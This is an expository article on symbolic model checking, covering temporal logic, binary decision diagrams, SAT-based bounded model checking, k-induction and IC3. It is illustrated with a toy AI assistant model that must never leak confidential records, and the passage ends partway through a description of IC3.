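# Symbolic model checking and the detection of deviations in AI behaviour

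## What model checking is and what counts as a deviation

Model checking is a way to find out whether a system can ever do something its designers ruled out. An engineer writes a mathematical description of the system, called the model, and a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, called the specification. A program then checks every behaviour the model permits and either confirms the specification or returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates it. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed the method independently in the early 1980s and shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. Engineers have since applied it to processor caches, railway interlocking and the collision-avoidance system of commercial aircraft.

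The "model" in model checking is the description that the program checks, and the method has no built-in connection with AI models. A neural network may be the system under study, but someone first has to turn it and whatever surrounds it into a model in this older sense.

Before model checking, engineers relied on hand-written proofs and simulation. Proofs did not scale. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, that proving a very short program correct could take a paper of many pages. Simulation runs the system on chosen or random inputs. McMillan (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, pointed out that the engineer has to find inputs that expose every fault and also know what the correct output would have been. In the multiprocessor protocol that McMillan studied, the errors came from long, intricate sequences of events that random simulation was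 very unlikely to hit. People who test an AI system with sample prompts face much the same problems, which is a good part of the reason for trying model checking on AI.

### States, transitions and runs

A state is a complete assignment of values to a system's variables at one moment. The state space is the set of all such assignments, and the transition relation is the set of pairs (state, next state) that the system allows. *NUSMV*, by Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues, describes a system as a tuple M = (S, I, R, L), where S is the finite set of states, I is the set of initial states, R is the transition relation, and L is a function that maps each state to the basic facts true in it. Such a tuple is usually called a Kripke structure, or more loosely a labelled transition system, though some writers reserve the looser name for graphs whose labels are on the transitions and name actions. A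 run starts in an initial state and follows R from state to state. By convention every state has at least one successor, so runs are infinite, and a system that has finished repeats its last state.

A state is reachable if some run gets to it. Cimatti and colleagues compute the reachable states of a three-bit counter that starts at 000 and adds one at each step. Their program starts with the set containing only 000, adds the successors of the states in the set each round, and has all eight states after seven rounds. A counter that adds two at each step has the same eight-state space, but from 000 it reaches only 000, 010, 100 and 110. A fault in state 111 would be harmless in that second counter, because no run reaches it.

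A less tidy example is an AI assistant in an office that keeps confidential records. Three yes/no variables describe it: r is 1 if the assistant has read a confidential record, a is 1 if it has approval to share, and l is 1 if it has leaked. All three start at 0. The assistant has three actions.

| Action | When it is available | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| read | always | r becomes 1 |
| approve | always | a becomes 1 |
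| send | always; in the repaired version, only if r = 0 or a = 1 | l becomes 1 if r = 1 and a = 0; otherwise nothing changes |

The specification is "l is never 1". The model leaves open which action comes next, so a state can have several successors, and a checker has to consider all of them. This suits a component whose choices nobody can predict, such as a language model picking the actions. The drawback is that the three bits leave out information, such as who gave the approval and for which record.

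### Saying what must happen

Temporal logic gives precise meanings to words like "never" and "until", which are used loosely in English. Amir Pnueli, a computer scientist, proposed it for reasoning about programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, for which a statement about the final result would be useless. It adds several operators to ordinary logic. G, F, X and U concern the moments along one run, while A and E concern the runs that may branch off from a state.

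| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later moment | G (l = 0): the assistant never leaks |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later moment | F (a = 1): approval comes sooner or later |
| X p ("next") | p holds in the next state | X (r = 1): one step from now the assistant has read a record |
| p U q ("until") | q holds at some moment, and p at every moment before it | (r = 0) U (a = 1): the assistant reads nothing before approval, and approval does come |
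| A ("on all paths") | the statement is true of every run from here | AG (l = 0): no run contains a leak |
| E ("on some path") | the statement is true of at least one run from here | EF (l = 1): some run contains a leak |

In Computation Tree Logic, or CTL, every G, F, X or U has an A or an E in front. Linear Temporal Logic, or LTL, has no such prefixes, and its formulas apply to all runs. Each logic can express properties that the other cannot. Clarke and colleagues give AG EF start, meaning that the system can always get back to its starting point, as a CTL property with no LTL equivalent.

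The model checking question is whether the specification is true in every initial state of M. Cimatti and colleagues checked two specifications on the counter. The first was AG AF carry, where carry is true when all three bits are 1. It holds because the counter always returns to 111. The second, AG AX carry, would require carry to be true in the next state, whatever the present state. The program returned "false" and printed a two-state run from 000 to 001 as a counterexample. Clarke thinks it "impossible to overestimate the importance" of counterexamples, and reports that some people use model checkers for them alone.

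Different kinds of specification need different evidence to refute them. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, as in G (l = 0), so a finite run ending in the bad event refutes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in F (a = 1). No finite run can refute that, because approval might still come later. In a finite model, the counterexample is therefore a run that enters a loop and repeats it forever without the good event ever happening.

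### When the question is how likely

Yes-or-no properties fit some AI systems poorly. A text generator that draws each word at random gives almost any sentence some chance of appearing, so it is usually false that a given sentence will never appear, and more useful to ask how probable it is. A Markov chain assigns a probability to each transition instead of only allowing it. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) defines the chain as a set of states, a matrix with the probability of each step, and the labels as before. The same paper describes probabilistic computational tree logic (PCTL) as CTL with a probability operator in place of "on all paths" and "on some path". In a tutorial for the model checker PRISM, the CTL formula ¬EF fail means that no run ever fails, and the PCTL formula P<0.1 [F fail] means that the probability of ever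 failing is below 0.1.

Suppose a system keeps working on a task with probability 0.5 at each step, finishes with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.1. Let x be the probability that it ever fails. Either it fails at this step, or it keeps working and faces the same odds again, so x = 0.1 + 0.5x. This gives x = 0.2, twice the risk at a single step. The property P<0.25 [F fail] is therefore true, and P<0.1 [F fail] is false.

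A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds a choice of action in each state, and a policy is a rule for making that choice. For example, the system above could have a second, cautious action, after which it keeps working with probability 0.9, finishes with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01. Under a policy that always takes this action, the system eventually fails with probability 0.1, since the failure probability x satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.9x. Fixing a policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. If the policy is unknown, a checker can compute the highest failure probability over all policies, which is 0.2 here.

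*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces this work to the 1980s, when the aim was to verify randomised algorithms. Security researchers later used the nondeterministic choices in a Markov decision process (MDP) to represent an attacker's possible actions. Robotics researchers now often compute a policy that satisfies a given formula, rather than check whether an existing model satisfies it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) covers both tasks.

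### Three senses of deviation

Model checkers mostly search for violations of a stated property. If the property is AG (l = 0), a deviation is any run in which l becomes 1.

Often, though, people have no list of properties, only an older system that they trust. A company may replace a large neural network with a compressed copy and want to know whether the copy ever behaves differently. A deviation is then a difference from the older system, which serves as the reference. McMillan lists several ways to define this exactly, which vary in strictness. Language containment requires that the reference can produce every sequence of events that the new system can, though the new system may do less. Conformance requires that the new system can safely replace the reference in any environment. Observational equivalence, the strictest of the three, requires that no outside experiment can tell the two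 systems apart.

McMillan thought the gap between formulas and reference systems was "mostly a question of notations", because one can translate a temporal formula into an automaton and compare that with the system. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990), in *Symbolic model checking*, accordingly derived procedures for CTL, equivalence and containment from a single algorithm. However, a given system can easily deviate in one sense but not the other. A new version of an assistant that refuses every request never leaks, but it differs from the old version. An exact copy of a leaky assistant still leaks, even though it matches its reference.

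The remaining sense of deviation is a departure from the expected course of a single run. For example, an operator expects the assistant to read the record, wait for approval and then send, but the log shows it reading a fourth record instead. The recorded sequence of states or actions in one run is called a trace, and a program that checks traces against a specification is a runtime monitor. A trace can prove that a safety property failed, but a clean trace doesn't show whether other runs would violate the specification. A model checker's "verified" result covers all runs of the model. What a departure means also depends on how the expected course is defined. Departing from a course set by a rule is a breach, while departing from one based on statistics from earlier runs shows only that this run was unusual, and unusual runs may be proper.

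Whichever sense applies, a model checker finds only deviations from something that somebody wrote down. An assistant that deletes the record after reading it does not violate "l is never 1". Nobody could state a rule against deletion in the three-bit model, because no variable records it. Sifakis, in his part of the Turing lecture, asks that requirements leave out no important information about the system. He adds that there is no consensus on what this means or how to achieve it, and that an exact description is probably impossible for any non-trivial system. He was writing about circuits and protocols, and the list of requirements is surely harder to finish for an assistant that people expect to be honest and helpful.

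A specification can also be true without showing that the system works as intended. McMillan warns that a contradiction in the description of a system can produce states with no successor, and that some specifications then hold vacuously. Similarly, "Every request eventually gets an answer" is true of a model in which, by mistake, no request ever arrives. Engineers therefore do well to check that the situations a specification covers can occur before they rely on a proof of it.

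### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if its "verified" answers are always true of the model it checked. It is complete if it settles every question of its kind, given enough time. A method that visits every reachable state of a finite model and tests "l is never 1" in each is both sound and complete. A method that runs a thousand tests and declares the system verified when all pass would be unsound, because the next run might leak.

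Many practical methods are sound but incomplete. They commonly check an over-approximation, a set that contains every behaviour of the system and perhaps some that it does not have. If nothing in this set breaks a safety property, the system satisfies the property. If a run in the set does break it, the system may be unable to perform that run. Clarke and colleagues call a violation that the system cannot perform a spurious counterexample, and the method must then refine the approximation or leave the question open. Completeness is often impossible when variables can take infinitely many values. *The NUXMV Symbolic Model Checker*, by Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, describes its procedures for temporal properties of such systems as "in general incomplete".

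Soundness in this sense applies only to the model. If the real assistant has a second way of sending messages that the model omits, a sound method can correctly return "verified" for the model while the assistant leaks information.

### State explosion and the name SMV

Visiting every state quickly becomes impractical, because a system with n yes/no variables has 2^n states. The assistant has 8, a system with 20 variables has about a million, and one with 300 has more states than the observable universe has atoms. When parts run side by side, their state counts can also multiply, so n processes with m states each can have m^n combined states. This growth is called the state explosion problem. Clarke and colleagues estimated that plain enumeration could comfortably handle around a million states. Computers have more memory now, but doubling the memory makes room for only one more yes/no variable.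 The problem is far worse for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^4699 different texts a thousand pieces long.

Explicit-state methods store and visit states one by one, while symbolic methods work on a formula or diagram that describes a whole set of states. In a system with 100 yes/no variables, the three-character formula r = 1 describes 2^99 states. If a program can compute the successors of a whole set from its formula, without listing the states, then the size of the formulas matters more than the number of states. Burch and colleagues refer to this effect in their subtitle, "10^20 states and beyond".

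McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built the first symbolic model checker for CTL in 1987. Two years later, while applying the technique to the cache protocol of a commercial multiprocessor, the Encore Gigamax, he developed SMV, short for Symbolic Model Verifier (Pecheur, 2001). He later extended it as Cadence SMV. NuSMV, a separate rewrite by Carnegie Mellon and IRST, a research institute in Trento, was first released in 1999. Its successor, nuXmv, added integers and real numbers to the input language, and the release notes for NuSMV's *Version 2.6.0* (2015) advised users to switch to it.

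As a result, the technique has two names. Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues called NuSMV "a new symbolic model verifier" in the title of a short paper and "a new symbolic model checker" in the title of the longer one. "Symbolic model checking" is the usual term in the research literature, but "symbolic model verification" still appears, for instance as a heading in *Model checking with nuXmv and NuSMV*, a set of course notes from LEAP at Chapman.

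## Representing many states at once with binary decision diagrams

Formulas are compact but awkward to search with, because many formulas can describe the same set of states. For example, "l = 0 or r = 1" describes the same states as "it is not the case that l = 1 and r = 0". A program that computes reachable states round by round must detect when a round has added nothing, by checking whether two formulas describe the same set. Every known method for checking this for arbitrary formulas can take time exponential in the number of variables. Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) avoid this problem because each set of states has exactly one diagram once an engineer has chosen an order for the variables.

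### Sets and transitions as yes/no functions

A set of states corresponds to a function that returns 1 for the states in the set and 0 for all others. For the office assistant, the function "l implies r" returns 0 for the two states in which the assistant has leaked without reading anything, and 1 for the other six. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) lists the logical operations that correspond to operations on sets. The union of two sets is the "or" of their functions (written ∨), the intersection is the "and" (∧), and the complement is the "not" (¬). S is a subset of T if S ∧ ¬T is 0 everywhere.

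The transition relation is a set of pairs, so its function needs two copies of each variable, say r, a and l for the present state and r', a' and l' for the next. The unrepaired assistant has this relation T, with one line for each of its three actions:

- read: r' = 1, a' = a and l' = l; or
- approve: r' = r, a' = 1 and l' = l; or
- send: r' = r, a' = a, and l' = 1 exactly when l = 1 or (r = 1 and a = 0).

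Of the 64 possible pairs of states, 17 satisfy T. A program can build the diagram for T directly from the three lines, without listing these pairs.

### From a decision tree to a diagram

To store the set "l implies r", start with a decision tree that tests r, then a, then l. Each test has a 0-branch and a 1-branch, and each of the eight paths ends in a leaf that carries a 1 if the state belongs to the set and a 0 if it doesn't. With seven tests and eight leaves, the tree is no smaller than a list. Bryant gives three rules for shrinking it without changing the function:

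1. Merge leaves that carry the same label. The eight leaves become two.
2. Merge tests of the same variable if their 0-branches lead to the same place and their 1-branches do too. Under r = 0, the two tests of l become one.
3. Remove any test whose two branches lead to the same place. Under r = 1, every path ends in 1, so the tests of l and then of a disappear. Under r = 0, both branches of a now lead to the single test of l, so this test of a disappears as well.

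Two of the seven tests remain. The diagram tests r and returns 1 if r = 1. If r = 0, it tests l and returns 1 if l = 0 and 0 if l = 1. It no longer tests a, because the value of a doesn't affect whether a state is in the set.

Diagrams of this general kind date back to C. Y. Lee in 1959 and Sheldon Akers in 1978. Randal Bryant, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, made them much more useful by requiring every path to test the variables in the same order. His *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) proved that each function then has exactly one fully reduced diagram, and that any other diagram of the function in that order has more nodes. The proof is by induction on the number of variables the function depends on. The first of these variables in the order must be at the top, because a test of any earlier variable would be redundant. Its two branches must lead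 to the reduced diagrams for the function with that variable set to 0 and to 1. These functions depend on fewer variables, so by the induction hypothesis their reduced diagrams are unique, and therefore the whole diagram is too.

In practice, programs never build the full tree. Somenzi's *Binary Decision Diagrams* describes the usual method, in which a program keeps all nodes in one table. Before creating a node, the program checks the table for one with the same variable and the same two branches, and reuses it if it exists. Equal sets are therefore stored as the same node, so the program can test whether two sets are equal by comparing two memory addresses. This takes the same time for sets of 10^30 states as for sets of ten.

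Combining small diagrams is also fast. To compute the "and" of two diagrams, the program takes the earliest variable in either one, computes the "and" with that variable set to 0 and again with it set to 1, and joins the two results under a node that tests the variable. It stores the result for each pair of nodes in a second table so that it doesn't have to combine the same pair twice. The work is then at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, however many states they represent.

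Deciding whether a formula has any solution is hard in general. With the formula's BDD, you can tell immediately by checking whether the diagram is just the leaf 0, so the difficulty lies in building the diagram, which may be enormous. Somenzi calls the assumption that the diagram already exists "non negligible".

### Computing the reachable states

Write x for all the present-state variables together and x' for the next-state ones. The reachable states come from repeating one step:

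R0 = Init

R(i+1) = R(i) ∨ Next(R(i)), where Next(S) = ∃x ( S(x) ∧ T(x, x') ), with the primes then removed

The conjunction S ∧ T keeps only the transitions that start in S. The quantifier ∃x ("for some x") then discards the starting states and leaves the set of states the transitions lead to. A program can do this one variable at a time, since ∃r f means "f with r = 0, or f with r = 1". *Symbolic Representation of Kripke Structures*, from the developers of NuSMV, calls the combined operation the relational product and treats it as a single operation on BDDs. The sets R(i) can only grow, and the model is finite, so eventually R(i+1) equals R(i). This set is called a fixed point, and the equality test on diagrams detects it immediately.

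For the unrepaired assistant, Init contains only the state 000, with the variables in the order r, a, l. From 000, T allows a step to 100 (by reading), to 010 (by approving) or back to 000 (by sending, which has no effect yet). After the program removes r, a and l, the remaining condition is that l' = 0 and that r' and a' are not both 1. Later rounds work the same way.

| Round | States added | States so far | Formula for the set | Tests in its BDD |
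|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1 | r = 0 and a = 0 and l = 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 100, 010 | 3 | l = 0, and r and a are not both 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 110, 101 | 5 | l = 0, or (r = 1 and a = 0) | 3 |
| 3 | 111 | 6 | l = 0 or r = 1 | 2 |
| 4 | none | 6 | unchanged | 2 |

The final set contains the six states that satisfy "l implies r". Its diagram has two tests, so it is smaller than the diagram for a single state.

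Suppose the model has 97 more bits unrelated to leaking, such as the text of a draft message, and each can take any value at any moment. The model then has 2^100 states. The extra bits don't affect which states are reachable, so the third rule removes every test of them and the diagram still has two nodes. It represents a set of about 9.5 × 10^29 states. A program can compute this number from the diagram alone, using a method in Bryant's survey. The method gives the leaf 1 the value 1, the leaf 0 the value 0, and each test the average of the values at the ends of its two branches. The test of l gets 1/2 and the test of r gets 3/4, so the set contains three quarters of the 2^100 states.

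The 97 bits add no nodes to the diagram for T because T does not constrain them. If they kept their values until some action changed them, T would have to require each bit's new value to equal its old one, which would take a few nodes per bit. The diagram would still be small, but its size would grow with the number of bits.

### Reading off the counterexample

The specification "l is never 1" fails as soon as some R(i) contains a state with l = 1. This happens in round 2, where 101 is the only such state. To find out how the assistant got there, the program works backwards. It computes the states from which one action leads to 101, intersects them with R1 and finds 100, from which the assistant sends. One more step back, within R0, it finds 000, from which the assistant reads. The counterexample is therefore "read, send". As Somenzi notes, a search by rounds reaches every state in the fewest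 possible steps, so the assistant has no shorter way to leak. In the repaired version, the search stops with four states, whose formula is l = 0 and whose diagram has one test.

The number of rounds can be a problem even when the diagrams stay small. The three-bit counter from the earlier example needed seven rounds to reach all its states, and a 32-bit counter would need over four billion. Burch and colleagues describe a remedy called iterative squaring. The program computes the set of pairs of states in which the second can be reached from the first in at most 1 step, then at most 2, 4, 8 and so on. For a billion states, about 30 rounds are enough. However, the diagrams for these sets of pairs often become impractically large, and Burch and colleagues say that plain iteration may be preferable if the system has no very long shortest paths.

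In each round, the program needs to compute successors only for the newly found states, because the successors of the older ones are already in the set. Somenzi points out that the program may also include any of the states it has already reached. A larger set can have a smaller diagram, as in the table above, so including old states is sometimes faster, although it would be pointless in a method that visits states one at a time.

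The other temporal operators are fixed points too. To find the states satisfying EG p, from which some run keeps p true forever, the procedure of Burch and colleagues starts with all states where p holds and repeatedly removes those that have no successor left in the set. If p is a = 0 in the assistant model, the procedure removes nothing, because the assistant can always read and so each of the four states with a = 0 has a successor with a = 0. The initial state is one of these four, so "approval comes sooner or later" is false, and the counterexample is an assistant that goes on reading forever. An engineer may find that run unrealistic. Burch and colleagues let the user add fairness constraints, conditions that must hold again and again along a run for the run to count. In this model, the constraint might be that the person who approves keeps getting a turn, which would require another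 variable.

### The pipeline experiment

None of this shows that the diagrams stay small for systems people would want to check. Burch and colleagues acknowledge that BDDs do not improve the worst case, and claim only that they work well on certain useful classes of functions. So they ran an experiment, which they describe in the 1992 journal version of their paper.

The systems were simple processor pipelines. Each had four registers and worked in three stages: fetch two numbers from the registers, combine them in an arithmetic unit, and write the result back. A bypass let the next instruction use a result before it had reached its register. The model included the complete contents of the registers and pipeline, and the control logic. The register width varied from 1 to 12 bits, and the arithmetic unit performed addition, exclusive-or (which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs 1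 where they differ), or both.

The main specification required that, unless the pipeline stalls, the destination register ends up holding the correct result. Since an instruction takes time to pass through, the formula compares the destination register three clock cycles from now with the source registers two cycles from now. CTL cannot directly refer to "the value three cycles from now" along a single run. The checker therefore first proved that the present state determines the register contents two and three cycles ahead, whatever inputs arrive.

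At 12 bits, the pipeline had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. According to the paper, methods that listed states explicitly had reached at most 10^8. For the 8-bit exclusive-or pipeline, the transition relation had 42,000 nodes and the check took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60, a 1980s workstation. As register width increased, the number of states grew exponentially, but the number of nodes in the transition relation grew only linearly and the running time polynomially.

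The paper attributes this to its variable order, which put all the variables for one bit position together. Exclusive-or treats each position separately, and addition passes a single carry bit to the next position. Apart from that carry, only a fixed number of control signals link neighbouring groups, so each extra bit of width adds a block of about the same size to the diagram. Including exclusive-or alongside addition roughly doubled the number of nodes.

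These were deliberately simple circuits with four registers each, so the experiment is better evidence about growth than about the processors of the time.

### Why the order of the variables matters

Suppose the office has n records, and the model has separate bits r_i, a_i and l_i for each one. The assistant acts on one record at a time, by reading it, getting approval for it or sending it, and each action changes only that record's bits. Each record has six reachable combinations, as before, so the whole system has 6^n reachable states, or about 6.5 × 10^77 for 100 records. The set has a simple description, which is that l_i implies r_i for every record.

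If the order is r_1, l_1, r_2, l_2 and so on, the diagram has 2n tests, or 200 for 100 records. It checks one record at a time and goes to the leaf 0 at the first violation. (The positions of the a_i don't matter, since the diagram never tests them.) If all the r_i come before all the l_i, the same set needs 2(2^n − 1) tests, or about 2.5 × 10^30 for 100 records. This is because l_i has to be 0 for every record the assistant has not read, so after testing every r_i, the diagram needs a separate node for each possible set of unread records, and there are 2^n such sets.

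The formula is a version of Bryant's standard example, a_1·b_1 + a_2·b_2 + … + a_n·b_n, where · means "and" and + means "or". For three pairs, the diagram has 6 tests with the good order and 14 with the bad one. For 20 pairs, it has 40 and 2,097,150.

Even with the good variable order, the intermediate sets in the search need larger diagrams than the final set. Whether a state is reachable within five actions depends on the total number of actions required across all the records, so the diagram needs separate nodes for different running totals. The number of nodes grows only as roughly the square of the number of records.

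A bad order never produces a wrong answer, but it can use up the memory before the program reaches an answer. Bryant classed the problem of finding the best order as coNP-complete in 1986, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. For 20 variables, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. Bryant found that a person who understood the system could usually pick an adequate order without much trouble, and later programs use rules of thumb. In sifting, the program moves each variable up and down through the order and leaves it where the diagram is smallest. Each trial is fairly quick because exchanging two neighbouring variables affects only the nodes for those two. Many programs pause to do this whenever the diagrams grow past some limit. Somenzi calls the approach very effective, but reports that it is not uncommon for reordering to take most of the time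 when checking systems that run over many steps.

### Multiplication and the flow of information

For some functions, no variable order keeps the diagram small. Bryant proved that the diagrams for the middle bits of the product of two n-bit numbers grow exponentially with n in every order. The lecture slides *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* report a total of 40,563,945 nodes for a 16-bit multiplier, growing by a factor of 2.86 with each additional bit. At that rate, a 32-bit multiplier would need around 8 × 10^14 nodes, or nearly 15,000 terabytes at Somenzi's estimate of 18 bytes per node on a 32-bit machine.

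A 32-bit multiplier has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. The 12-bit pipeline had about ten billion times as many reachable states. Whether BDDs can handle a system therefore depends far more on its regularity than on its number of states.

One way to make "regularity" more precise is to draw the circuit in a line and count the wires that cross each point. Bryant's survey gives a bound for circuits with n inputs whose signals all run in one direction. If at most w wires cross any point, some order gives a diagram of at most n × 2^w nodes. An adder in this form has w = 3 at any length, because only the carry and a few local signals cross, so it needs at most 8n nodes. If w grows along with n, the bound becomes exponential and no longer guarantees a small diagram. Burch and colleagues expected their method to fail in such cases, and wrote that the diagram would quickly become unmanageable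 if the arithmetic unit could multiply, or shift a number by a variable distance. The same concern applies to neural networks, where each unit typically computes a weighted sum of many inputs.

McMillan extended this reasoning from single functions to whole systems. According to Bryant's survey, the transition relation grows only linearly with the number of components if the components form a line or a tree and each holds only a bounded amount of information about the state of the others. Rings also qualify, because one can flatten a ring into a line with signals running both ways. McMillan's examples included a hierarchical cache for a multiprocessor and a ring of circuits that take turns using a shared resource.

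The rules for an AI assistant could well satisfy these conditions if each approval concerns one record and each record has its own few bits. They would fit them less well if permission for one record depended on the exact combination of all the others the assistant had read. A designer who wants to verify such a system therefore has a reason to prefer rules that treat each record separately.

The transition relation T can have a small diagram even when the set of reachable states needs an exponentially large one. McMillan constructed such a system, with components that form a simple line. The search can therefore start with a small T and still run out of memory several rounds later, and it is hard to tell in advance whether this will happen. Somenzi also cites a classical result that almost all sets of states need exponentially large diagrams, because n variables allow 2^(2^n) different sets,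 far more than there are small diagrams. BDDs succeed because the sets that come up in engineering are unusual, since people build the systems from repeated parts with few connections.

Assessments of how reliably the method works differ. Chaki and Gurfinkel (2018), in *BDD-Based Symbolic Model Checking*, call it one of the most celebrated breakthroughs in formal verification. They credit it with extending verification to state spaces several orders of magnitude larger, and describe its later use on software, including programs whose variables are all yes/no. Yang, in *Techniques for Reducing the Computational Requirements of Symbolic Reachability Analysis*, calls the purely BDD-based approach "unreliable for designs of realistic size and functionality". The two judgements are compatible, since a method can handle 10^29 states in one design and fail on a single multiplier in the next. Yang's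 first remedy was to combine the diagrams with SAT solvers, which look for a solution to a formula without first building a diagram of all its solutions.

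## Searching with logic solvers instead of diagrams

A single run that ends in a leak is enough to show that a leak is possible, and a SAT solver can search for one directly, without building a diagram of all reachable states. The solver takes a formula over yes/no variables and either returns values that make it true or reports that there are none. It guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and revises a guess when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction as a new constraint, so they don't repeat the same combination of guesses.

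The worst case is still exponential, but the solver stores no diagram, and its default way of choosing variables usually works well enough that nobody has to find a good order by hand. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues wrote in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999) that BDD-based checkers could usually handle hundreds of state variables, while SAT solvers could handle formulas with thousands of variables. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a formula about a run needs a fresh copy of every state variable for each step.

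### Bounded model checking

Biere and colleagues called their method bounded model checking. For a chosen number of steps k, the program writes "there is a run of k steps from a starting state to a bad state" as one formula:

Init(x0) ∧ T(x0, x1) ∧ T(x1, x2) ∧ … ∧ T(x(k−1), xk) ∧ Bad(xk)

Here x0 stands for all the variables at the start, x1 for the same variables one step later, and so on. Init and T are the same as in the BDD search, and Bad describes the states that violate the specification. For the unrepaired office assistant, Bad is "l = 1". The program tries one value of k after another:

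- For k = 0, Init requires l = 0 and Bad requires l = 1 in the same state, so there is no solution.
- For k = 1, the assistant would have to leak by sending from a starting state with r = 1. The only starting state has r = 0, so again there is no solution.
- For k = 2, the last action has to be a send from a state with r = 1 and a = 0. Reading takes the assistant from 000 to such a state, so the solver returns 000, 100 and 101, which is the run "read, send".

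Like the BDD search, this method finds a shortest counterexample. Each extra step adds one copy of the variables and one copy of T, so the formula grows steadily, but the solver's running time is much less predictable.

A finite formula can also describe the looping runs that refute liveness properties. Biere and colleagues give the example of a three-bit register that should shift in a 0 at each step until it is empty (000), but shifts in a 1 by mistake. To refute "the register is eventually empty", the program requires that no state in the run is 000 and that a transition leads from the last state back to a state in the run. For k = 2, in one solution, the register contains 111 throughout.

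Biere and colleagues deliberately tested circuits that BDDs handle badly. One was a 16-bit multiplier that works by repeated shifting and adding. They compared its output with that of a standard multiplier, one bit at a time. An improved version of SMV ran out of memory on the ninth bit, with a gigabyte available. PROVE, a SAT tool, verified all 16 output bits in under 18 minutes.

The comparison was designed to favour SAT, but it shows that symbolic checking can have some success on a multiplier. *Bounded Model Checking* (Cimatti, 2003) reports that industry received the method well and that it is widely seen as a complement to BDDs.

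### What a clean result leaves open

A check that finds no bug within k steps does not rule out one at step k + 1. For example, if an assistant leaks only on its hundredth action, the checks for k = 0 to 99 all find nothing.

Biere and colleagues ran into this limit with a circuit that shares a resource among several users. They wanted to show that every request eventually gets an answer. When they broke the 15-user version on purpose, the SAT tools found a counterexample in about a second, while the improved SMV took 24 minutes. For the correct version, the SAT tools could only show that no counterexample existed with k = 5 or k = 10. They had no bound on how long a counterexample might be, so they could not claim a proof.

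One bound is the diameter of the model, the smallest number d such that any state reachable from another is reachable from it in at most d steps. If no run of up to d steps leaks, no run does. The repaired assistant has a diameter of 2. But to confirm a diameter, a program has to show that for every longer run there is a run of at most d steps with the same endpoints. An ordinary SAT formula does not allow this combination of "for every" and "there is", and Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient procedure for it.

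A shortest counterexample never visits a state twice, so a program can use an easier check, which looks for runs that never repeat a state. *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2024), a set of TU Graz lecture slides, gives the rule of increasing k until no such run of k steps exists from a starting state. For the repaired assistant, this happens at k = 3.

If the model also has the 97 bits for a draft message, which can change freely at every step, the diameter is still 2. But a run can now go through every possible draft before the assistant reads anything, again after it reads, and again after it gets approval, without repeating a state. The longest such run has 3 × 2^97 states, or about 4.8 × 10^29, so this stopping rule is useless here.

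### Induction and k-induction

A proof by induction covers runs of any length. It shows that the property holds in every starting state and that every transition from a state with the property leads to another state with the property. A property that meets both conditions is called inductive, and it holds in every reachable state.

For the repaired assistant, l starts at 0. Reading and approving do not change l, and sending can no longer set it to 1, because the assistant cannot send when r = 1 and a = 0. The solver finds no solution to "l = 0 ∧ T ∧ l' = 1", which confirms this. Checking one step is enough to show that l stays 0, with or without the draft message.

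Many true properties are not inductive. Suppose the office chooses a different repair, the approval-first design. The assistant can send at any time, as in the original, but can read only if a = 1. It also has a fourth action, edit, which changes only the draft. This assistant never leaks either, because it never has a record without approval. But the induction test fails on the state 100, where l = 0 and a send makes l = 1. No run reaches 100, but the test includes it because it covers every state where l = 0.

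*Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) described induction-based methods that can overcome this, now known as k-induction. The program assumes that the property holds in k consecutive states, instead of one, and checks that it holds in the next one. It separately uses bounded model checking to rule out a violation near the start. Without the edit action, k = 2 is enough for the approval-first design, because no action leads into the state 100.

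With editing, the assistant can stay at r = 1, a = 0 and l = 0 for many steps while the draft changes, and then leak. The solver may therefore return an imaginary run that starts in an unreachable state and satisfies "l = 0" for as many steps as the proof requires. If the program excludes runs that repeat a state, k-induction eventually succeeds on any finite model, but here it would need k = 2^97 + 1. Bradley notes in *Understanding IC3* that the necessary k is sometimes small in practice but can be prohibitively large.

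A person would instead add the missing fact, "r = 0 or a = 1". This fact is inductive, and once the solver can assume it, so is "l = 0". Sometimes, though, no single fact can be proved first. Bradley describes a program that starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and replaces both with their sum at each step. Proving that y ≥ 1 always holds requires x ≥ 0, and the two facts are inductive only together. If y = 1 and x = −1, the next y is 0, and if x = 0 and y = −1, the next x is −1.

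### How IC3 finds an invariant

*SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced IC3, an algorithm that finds such missing facts automatically. Many researchers call it property-directed reachability, or PDR. IC3 sends the solver many small queries about single steps instead of one formula for a long run.

IC3 keeps a list of sets called frames. F0 contains the starting states, and each later frame Fi contains every state reachable within i steps and usually some others. Each frame includes the one before it, and every successor of a state in Fi is in F(i+1). The program proceeds as follows:

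1. It asks the solver for a bad predecessor, a state in the newest frame from which one step violates the property.
2. It checks whether any state in the previous frame leads to that bad predecessor. If so, the state it finds becomes the next target, one frame earlier. A chain of targets that reaches F0 is a counterexample.
3. If no state in the previous frame leads to the target, the program adds a blocking clause that excludes the target from the frame. It first generalises the clause, so that it excludes as many other states as possible.
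4. When the newest frame has no bad predecessors left, the program opens another frame and tries to carry the existing clauses forward into it. If two neighbouring frames become equal, the property holds.

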